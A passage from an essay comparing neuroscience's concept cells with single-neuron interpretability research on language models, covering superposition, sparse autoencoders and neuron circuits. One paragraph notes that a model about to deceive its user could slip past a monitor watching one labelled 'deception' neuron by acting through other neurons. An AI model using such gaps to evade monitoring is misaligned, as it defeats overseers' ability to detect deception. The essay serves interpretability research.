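Their luck in finding these cells is itself evidence. Suppose a fraction f of cells responds to a concept, and someone records n cells at random. Each cell fails to respond with probability 1 − f, so all n fail with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one responds is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this kind of reasoning in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* on a larger set of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. They estimated that the medial temporal lobe has around a billion neurons and that an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things. The table applies the formula to three possibilities, using 20,000 as the number of things.

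| Possibility | f | Cells per concept | Chance that a given picture excites one of 42 cells | Expected number of effective pictures out of 88 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One cell for each concept | 0.0000001% | 1 | 0.000004% | 0.000004 |
| Many cells for each concept, but only one concept per cell | 0.005% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| The estimate by Waydo and colleagues | 0.54% | 5.4 million | 20% | 17.9 |

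In each real session, an average of 16.4 pictures made at least one unit respond. If each concept had one cell, researchers would need about 270,000 sessions to find one such picture. With 50,000 cells per concept, they would still find one only every five or six sessions.

Waydo and colleagues began by treating all values of f as equally likely, then updated on the responses in each session, which gave a likely range of 0.2 to 1 percent. If f is 0.54 percent, about five million cells respond to a typical picture, and each cell responds to between 50 and 150 concepts. These two results are linked because the number of cells times the concepts per cell must equal the number of concepts times the cells per concept.

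The model predicts that about 16 of the 42 units in a session will respond to something, but on average only about eight did. This would happen if some cells respond to many things and others to almost none, whereas the model assumes that all cells are equally selective. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9 percent. Other biases inflate the estimate, because the patients saw people and places they already knew and electrodes miss cells that stay silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound.

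They also consider that these cells may track what is recent or familiar, perhaps a few hundred things at a time. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of those things, though millions of cells would still respond to each picture. So the evidence that many cells respond to each concept is stronger than the evidence that each cell responds to many concepts, which depends on a guess about how many things the system represents.

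### What a cell responds to and what it represents

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought his colleagues had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009), he defended *localist* models of the mind, in which one unit stands for one familiar thing, such as a word. His opponents favoured parallel distributed processing models, which store knowledge as patterns across many units.

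Bowers distinguished what a unit responds to from what it represents. In a localist model of reading, the unit for "dog" is also slightly active for "dig" and "fog", because they share letters with it, but it still represents "dog". In the same way, a cell that fires for both Aniston and Kudrow could be an Aniston cell that Kudrow partly activates. A cell could then respond to the estimated 50 to 150 things and still represent only one. Bowers also accepted that many cells could represent the same thing, so the sampling argument alone doesn't refute him.

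David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had defined distributed representation too narrowly, since it can include very selective units. They mainly objected that he had no good way to specify what a localist unit means. If a cell fires for both Aniston and Kudrow, he needs a way to decide which of them it represents and which response is a side effect. Choosing the person who evokes the stronger response repeats the habit of naming a cell after its preferred stimulus.

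This objection is hard to answer with recordings, because both sides can accept all of them. Knowing how the cells that receive the signal use it would help, but an electrode in the hippocampus doesn't show that.

Quian Quiroga later called these neurons *concept cells*, meaning cells that respond to very few things, in whatever form those things appear, and often to several that are related. He regarded the question of whether they are gnostic units as a matter of words, since one could still insist that a cell has a single meaning, such as "Jedi" or "the blonde women in *Friends*". He was more interested in their role in memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already noted that people who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so the Aniston cell is probably not what lets someone see her face. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*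 (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) argues that the cells mostly leave out sensory detail, and that a full memory combines their activity with detail held in the neocortex.

### The sentiment neuron and the Spider-Man neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI found what looked like a neuron for a single concept. They had trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's 4,096 units. The classifier relied heavily on one unit. On a standard set of film reviews, this unit alone gave 92.3 percent accuracy, against 92.9 percent for all 4,096. When they held it at a high or low value while the network wrote text, the reviews came out positive or negative. They concluded that this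 unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by removing the unit and training the classifier on the rest. Its accuracy barely changed. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. The original result was correct in that the neuron carries enough information to classify a review, but so do many other groups of units. The comparison of 92.3 with 92.9 percent could not show this, because adding units that carry the same information barely improves accuracy.

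The follow-up shows that a classifier can extract sentiment from other units, but it does not show that the network itself uses those units for sentiment. The experiment in which Radford and his colleagues changed the tone of the text is still good evidence that the sentiment neuron had an effect.

Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and others (2021) found a closer match to the Halle Berry cell in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". The comparison with the cells in patients is their own. Unlike researchers recording from patients, they could test a neuron on an enormous number of pictures and sort the pictures by how strongly the neuron responded. A neuron for Donald Trump responded most to Trump and more weakly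 to his political associates, much as the Aniston cell responded to Kudrow.

They also showed that a response to written names can cause errors. When an apple had a paper label reading "iPod" on it, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Halle Berry cell's response to her written name had seemed the best evidence that the cell was abstract, but in CLIP the same kind of response also meant that the model could mistake a word for the thing it names.

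### Cammarata's case for the single neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata published an essay on how much single neurons mean, which he described as a working hypothesis. OpenAI's 2023 labelling project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata reported preliminary audits of a much newer model, Qwen3-32B, and counted the two *poles* of each neuron separately, one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

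He also went back to the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, not cats or cars. Its positive pole responds to the pointed faces of foxes, flames, and jets of water spreading from a fireboat. Its negative pole responds to round things such as balls and wheels.

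Two changes in method led to this. Researchers had been generating images to maximize the neuron's activation, and these filled up with whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network much as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Many descriptions would fit the cats and cars alone, but the foxes, flames and wheels rule out most of them.

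Cammarata reinterprets a second well-known case in a similar way. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a signal for cars that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as though the network were storing cars there for lack of space. Closer study, including tests that cut connections, showed that the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which cars do as often as dogs. He adds that no later part of the network reads the supposed hidden combination back out.

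To see what a network does when it really has too few neurons, 高 cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that each of the ten neurons was still interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition's prediction that a network short of neurons will represent unrelated features in the same neuron. It doesn't refute the theory, because networks trained with too few neurons could still behave differently in other layers or on text.

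Cammarata's own explanation for most of the remaining neurons with several meanings is *recursive generalization*. A neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones, which lead to further meanings in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, because they would miss the word "diy" that connects them.

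### What counts as one job

Almost any two responses can be linked in one coherent history if there are enough intermediate steps. In 高's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond also to broccoli, by way of colour, shape and the animals found in flower fields. Plaut and McClelland's objection to Bowers applies here too, since something has to determine which responses belong to the neuron's main function and which are offshoots or a second function.

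Researchers can test the idea by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether the neuron responded to "iy" first, "diy" next and "do it yourself" last. If the three responses appeared together or in another order, the idea would be wrong. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons develop in this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. Neuroscientists could not do the same for the Aniston cell, because they would need recordings from before the patient had heard of Aniston.

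Another approach relies less on a person's sense of what belongs together. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, sort a neuron's firings into *modes* according to which other neurons drive it and which ones use its output. By this measure, most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect, though some are polysemantic. The dispute over the Aniston cell lacked this kind of evidence about what receives a neuron's signal.

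Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact figure of 90 percent. It varies with how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. The Titanic neuron activates strongly on text about the ship, but more weakly on text about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. The figure also depends on whether activations are ranked by percentile or by their size relative to the strongest, and on whether equivalent idioms in two languages count as one thing. Errors in the tools can lower it. Some of the Titanic neuron's firings seemed unrelated to the ship because a tool checked only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". In sets of neurons that he examined more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small. He kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

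Other researchers were divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. His objection is compatible with 90 percent of poles having a main job, since short descriptions of the parts fall far short of explaining how the parts work together. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling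 study to test the 90 percent figure.

### One meaning per neuron and one neuron per meaning

The sampling problem that Waydo and colleagues used probability theory to solve does not arise in a language model, because researchers can record every neuron. Suppose that 20 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to Colorado. A random sample of 42 neurons would have a 0.2 percent chance of including even one of them, but a researcher who recorded every neuron would find all 20.

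The count still depends on what qualifies as a response. In the patients, lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three raised the estimated fraction of responding cells from 0.54 to 1.2 percent. A researcher studying a language model also has to choose a threshold, but can repeat the count at every level and report how it changes.

Full access also lets researchers ask separately whether a neuron responds to only one concept and whether only one neuron responds to a given concept. The phrase "grandmother cell" conflates these questions. If three neurons each fire only for Colorado, each neuron responds to one concept, but Colorado has three neurons. If one neuron fires for both Colorado and tornadoes, and no other neuron fires for either, each concept has a single neuron, but that neuron responds to two concepts.

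Cammarata's 90 percent is an answer to the first question. Even if the figure were 100 percent, we would not know how many neurons share each job. Shone and Dunlap have evidence on both questions. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, and they found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. So a fact can be spread across many neurons, each of which can be interpreted by itself.

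This matters for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by watching a labelled neuron. If a neuron fires only when a model is about to deceive its user, its firing is a good reason for alarm. But the model may still be about to deceive while that neuron is silent, through other neurons with the same function, and the only way to rule this out is to look for them.

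## Distributed coding and the dispute over superposition

If several neurons have the same function, monitoring one of them will miss the others. Neuroscientists have faced a harder version of this problem, because some quantities cannot be read from any one cell's activity and can be recovered only by combining many cells, each of which responds to many things. Researchers who study artificial networks came to a similar view through the superposition hypothesis, and many of them switched from single neurons to sparse autoencoders. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, using experiments that nobody can do in a brain.

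### The direction of a reach

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to hold down a button in front of them and then reach for one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. They studied 282 cells in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm. For 224 of these, a simple formula fitted the firing rate:

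d = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's middle firing rate, and k is how far the rate rises and falls around b. In one cell, b and k were both about 17 impulses per second. The cell fired about 35 times a second for movements in its preferred direction, 26 times for movements 60 degrees away, and hardly at all for movements in the opposite direction. None of the cells fired for only one or two neighbouring directions.

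The rate of one such cell is not enough to determine the direction of a movement, because a movement 60 degrees to the left of the preferred direction produces the same rate as one 60 degrees to the right. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined the cells by drawing an arrow for each one along its preferred direction, with length d − b, and reversing the arrow if the cell fired below its middle rate. They called the sum of the arrows the *population vector*.

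For example, suppose one cell fires most for rightward movements and another for upward ones, and k is 10 for both. When the arm moves 30 degrees above horizontal, the first contributes an arrow of length 8.7 to the right (10 cos 30°) and the second an arrow of length 5 upwards (10 cos 60°). Their sum points 30 degrees above horizontal. With all 224 cells, the true direction generally fell within the margin of error around the population vector. In related two-dimensional experiments, the vector pointed towards the target before the monkey moved, even when the monkey had to wait.

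Each cell in this distributed code is easy to describe with a preferred direction and two numbers, but no single cell gives the direction of the reach. The experimenters did the calculation, and it doesn't show that the spinal cord adds vectors. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* disputes that the cells represent directions. On that view, the activity of the whole population at one moment drives its activity at the next, and this explains the activity better than the tuning of single cells does.

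### Object categories in the weaker responses

By 2001, researchers using fMRI had found an area on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds most to faces, and another that responds most to places. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a category corresponds to a pattern of strong and weak responses across the whole region, rather than each area representing only the category it responds to most.

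Haxby and colleagues scanned six people who were looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images, and divided each person's scans into two halves. To tell chairs from shoes, for example, they checked whether the pattern of voxel responses to chairs in one half correlated better with the other half's pattern for chairs than with its pattern for shoes. This method identified the right category in 96 percent of comparisons, where guessing would get 50 percent.

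They then left out every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94 percent. Using only the voxels that responded most to faces, they could still identify categories 83 percent of the time, and did better than chance for all of them except shoes. This is possible because two categories can produce different patterns with the same average response. If two voxels in the house area respond at 2 and 4 to chairs, and at 4 and 2 to shoes, the average is 3 for both, but which voxel responds more distinguishes chairs from shoes.

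Haxby and colleagues concluded that weak responses are an integral part of how the brain represents objects. Their data support the narrower claim that weak responses carry information about objects. Researchers can use that information to compute correlations whether or not the rest of the brain uses it. Haxby and colleagues also acknowledged that some patients lose the ability to recognize faces but not other things, which is hard to explain if the representation of faces is spread so widely. The results also do not show that individual cells are unselective. Each voxel pools so many cells that a mixture of highly selective chair cells and shoe cells, in proportions that vary from voxel to voxel, would produce the same kind of pattern.

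### Mixed selectivity and the exclusive-or problem

Recordings from single cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and short-term memory, avoid the pooling problem. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed cells in monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects (*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, 2013). Many cells responded to seemingly disordered mixtures of several aspects of the task. When the researchers eliminated individual cells' selectivity for one aspect, they could still decode that aspect from the population's combined activity.

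Two cells can together indicate an object's colour even if neither does so alone. Suppose the first fires for red circles and blue squares, and the second fires for all circles. Neither fires more often for red than for blue. But the object is red when both cells fire or neither does, and blue when only one fires.

Mixed responses are also useful to whatever receives the signal. Suppose a receiving neuron computes a *linear readout*, meaning it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a monkey that sees picture A or B, then A′ or B′, and must respond to the matching pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. This is a version of the *exclusive-or* problem, in which the right answer depends on whether two things agree.

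Let a be 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and let t be 1 if the second is A′ and 0 if it is B′. A readout with weights p and q and threshold θ fires when pa + qt > θ. It fires for B with B′, where both inputs are 0, only if θ is below 0. It stays silent for the two mismatched pairs only if neither p nor q is greater than θ. Then p + q is at most 2θ, which is lower than θ because θ is negative, so the readout cannot also fire for A with A′, whatever the weights and threshold.

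Adding one mixed neuron m, which fires only when A′ follows A, solves the problem:

| Pictures | a | t | m | 2m − a − t | Above −0.5? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A, then A′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A, then B′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| B, then A′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| B, then B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

There are 16 ways to assign "respond" or "don't respond" to the four pairs. With only a and t, a linear readout can produce 14 of them, and with m added it can produce all 16. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue more generally that highly specialized neurons limit the responses a linear readout can generate, while mixed neurons allow a huge number. The mixture has to be nonlinear, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* emphasizes. A neuron that fired in proportion to a + t would add nothing, because the readout can already add a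 and t.

A neuron in a transformer's MLP layer can do this directly. If it computes ReLU(a + t − 1), its activation is 1 when a and t are both 1, and 0 otherwise, which makes it m. So we should expect many neurons in language models to respond to combinations. But a neuron with mixed selectivity isn't necessarily hard to describe. The label "A′ after A" describes m well, and m counts as mixed only because the experimenter chose to describe the task by first picture and second picture.

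Training can also change how mixed the responses are. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the cells' selectivity was random and nonlinearly mixed at first, then became simpler and more structured over several days of training. The structured activity then carried over to new stimuli. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports cells selective for only a number or only a decision in the same region as cells that respond to combinations.

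### How many features fit into 4,096 dimensions

Mixed selectivity explains why a neuron might respond to a useful combination of things, while superposition would explain why it responds to unrelated things. The argument for superposition is geometric, since a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but room for far more that are nearly perpendicular.

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. If both have length 1, their overlap can be measured by their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis leaves the dot product unchanged and makes it equal to the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical overlap is about 1/√d. For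 d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose a model with d = 4,096 dimensions assigns a random direction to each of 100,000 features, and checks whether a feature is present by taking the dot product of the current activations with its direction. A feature that is present with strength 1 contributes 1 to the result. If k other features are also present at that strength, their small overlaps add random noise of about √(k/d). Suppose the model counts a feature as present if the result exceeds 0.5. With 40 features active, the noise is about 0.1, and a false alarm among the 100,000 features is rare. With 400 active, the noise is about 0.31, and about 5,500 false alarms would occur. So 100,000 features can share 4,096 dimensions, but only if very few are active at once. These figures are only a rough guide, because training can find better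 arrangements than random ones.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Towards Monosemanticity* summarizes their finding that superposition can arise naturally during training when the features useful to a network are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most of the data. If real models do this, reading them one neuron at a time is the wrong approach, because a single neuron's activation then reflects many features.

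### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Trenton Bricken and colleagues wrote the follow-up, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They had first tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and splits its prediction equally among the other three tokens when it is off. Its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both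 A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

So a polysemantic neuron isn't, by itself, evidence of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction and gives other ways in which one can occur without the other. For example, two features may lie in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although each feature has its own dimension.

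Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and most closely examined an autoencoder with 4,096 features. They found its features easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or they are a convenient description made afterwards.

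In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable because they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Automated scoring gave the same ranking. But looking at contexts tests only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. The "John" neuron in Llama would also have looked uninterpretable by this test.

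### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

A sparse autoencoder reproduces the original activations only approximately, and researchers have to train one for each part of the model they study. These drawbacks are worth accepting if the features give a simpler account of what the model does than the neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features do this.

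Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers gave each neuron a score, which was the change in its activation between the two sentences multiplied by an estimate of how much that change affects the model's preference. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons as the *circuit* and checked it with two ablations on new sentences:

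- *Faithfulness*: they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- *Completeness*: they set the neurons inside the circuit to their averages instead. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can produce the preference.

For example, suppose the model favours "are" by 4 points normally and by 0 points when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone favours "are" by 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model favours "are" by 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

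About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. According to Arora and colleagues, neurons had looked worse in previous comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the activations of the neurons themselves. Switching to neuron activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, as one would expect if the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes special and the residual stream has no special axes. A better method for scoring neurons closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

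They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful labels, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Steering one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These are good tests of the labels because the effects matched the groups' meanings, although the "state" group alone failed to change the top answer. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 also had high scores. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

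### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues examined a whole model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rather than one task. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, many MLP neurons belong to small groups called experts, and a router selects which experts process each token. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss had been 2, it would have become 2.058, and the model would have given the correct token about 6 percent less probability on a typical prediction.

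Haxby and colleagues showed that weak responses carry information, but they could not run an experiment like this one, silencing those responses to see whether people still recognized a chair. In Qwen, weak activations may also carry a lot of information, but on average the model predicts text nearly as well without them. Neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range, which is also where Tigges and colleagues' descriptions are most accurate.

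The study that found that most neurons have a single dominant mode, or role in the network, also included random directions as a baseline. This baseline is necessary because having few modes would count in favour of neurons only if random directions had more.

The labels also did well in two tests that are harder than telling a neuron's text from random text. The first depends on what the neuron does in the model. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with values simulated from the label. For strong activations, this reversed 73 percent of the reversible damage. In the second test, a model given the labels could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

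Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once supports the same conclusion. It doesn't rule out neurons whose positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings, since a neuron can't activate both ways at the same time. In the same work, done for the Anthropic Fellows Program, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers another old objection to neurons, that each layer might use its own code.

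### A smaller share and a larger number

The Qwen result came from one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many neurons it must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the ordinary models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family it falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rises about 20-fold. The same thing happens in the other families:

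| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures are consistent with the circuits of 100 or 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues measured only the model's preference between two forms of a verb and held all the other neurons at their average values rather than at zero. Keeping every prediction about ordinary text nearly intact takes far more neurons. The relevant number depends on what a researcher wants to explain. A person could read 200 labels to learn why a model wrote "are", but could not read 286,000 labels for each token of an essay.

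inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2 percent figure depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. When the study included that shared expert, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12 percent. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline suggested.

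A further objection is that neurons in experts look very selective on tokens that the router has already sorted. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and warns that the result may not carry over, because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

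### Where superposition might remain

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model even if its neurons are mostly readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. Her claim covers well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

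This is plausible because all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

The overlaps cause a different problem for anyone reading the connections between neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic, but they argue that even perfectly interpretable components would have misleading connections, because they pass information through a stream with too few dimensions. Two components that never interact on real text can appear to have a strong link. If all 458,752 output vectors pointed in random directions, their typical overlap with the direction another neuron reads would be 0.016, but the largest would be around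 0.075. A list of a neuron's strongest connections could therefore include some that exist only by chance. Researchers can find out which connections matter by changing them and running the model.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a problem for labelling both neurons and autoencoder features. Hewitt trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so a label for that vector might hold at one activation strength and fail at another. However, Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, and ordinary neurons may rarely do so.

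### Models in which neurons do badly

Two other studies give less encouraging results for single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. A few components accounted for much of the variation, as expected from how principal components are defined. They also strongly affected what the network did, and people in a user study found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should not use neurons as their units.

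*Darkness Visible* (2026) examines the last MLP layer of GPT-2, the family of models that OpenAI used for its first automated neuron labels. It identifies 27 neurons that are readable on their own, which help route information, and classifies about 3,040 as entangled. It suggests that the entangled neurons hold distributed knowledge and that sparse autoencoders would be most useful for them.

These results count against a general claim that neurons are readable, but not against the same claim about particular models. Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting the last layer of InceptionV1 partly to its architecture. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model hold more features without becoming less sparse.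 Llama and Qwen have gated neurons, while AlexNet and GPT-2 do not. The studies also used different methods, so architecture may explain only part of the difference. Running one method on models that differ only in architecture would show how much it explains. As testingthewaters points out, it is also unknown whether the techniques work on commercial models whose architectures are secret.

### Readable parts of a distributed code

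The cells in the monkeys' motor cortex showed that a distributed code can have readable parts. Each fact in Llama similarly seems to involve many neurons, most of which have a recognizable meaning. So Cammarata could be right about single neurons even if facts have no single location. Superposition is a stronger claim than distributed coding, because it implies that the parts are arbitrary mixtures that a researcher has to separate before reading them. The results of 2026 count against this for the neurons of some recent models, but not against distributed coding, which the study by Shone and Dunlap supports.

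Researchers can measure every neuron in a language model, which lets them settle some questions that neuroscientists have had to leave open. They can test whether a particular model needs its weak responses by removing them, although other neurons sometimes compensate for those removed. They can also test whether the model uses information that an outside observer can decode, by changing that information and tracing the effect. Rigotti and colleagues could decode an aspect of the task from a population of neurons, but they could not change the activity of every cell to see which decision the monkey would then make.

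Recording more of a model's activations cannot show which units are its true parts. Researchers can describe the same activations in terms of neurons, principal components or (with some error) autoencoder features, and can only compare how well each description serves a purpose. For subject-verb agreement in Llama, neurons and autoencoder features gave circuits of about the same size. In that case, neurons have a practical advantage because they need no second network and introduce no reconstruction error.

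It also does not determine how much of a model's behaviour a description has to preserve. The figure of 286,000 neurons for the largest Gemma 3 model depends on allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai chose that limit to match the result for Qwen, not because a larger loss would be unacceptable or a smaller one unimportant. A stricter limit would require more neurons and would restore some of the weak responses that had seemed dispensable.

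## Reverse inference from brain scans and from labelled neurons

To label a neuron, researchers choose text and record how the neuron responds. Anyone who uses that neuron to monitor a model has to reason in the opposite direction and infer from its firing that the model is doing what the label describes. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*. It was already common in brain imaging in 2006, when the psychologist Russell Poldrack worked out how much activity in a brain area reveals about what a person's mind is doing.

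### What activity in Broca's area reveals

A typical imaging experiment starts from a known task. For example, people read sentences in the scanner, and some area becomes more active than it was during a control task. The result supports a claim of the form "when people process language, this area is active".

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of papers that reasoned in reverse, from brain activity to mental process. Researchers found activity in an area, noted that a certain mental process had activated the same area in earlier studies, and concluded that their own subjects were engaged in that process. In one experiment, the striatum, which is involved in reward, was more active when rats suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

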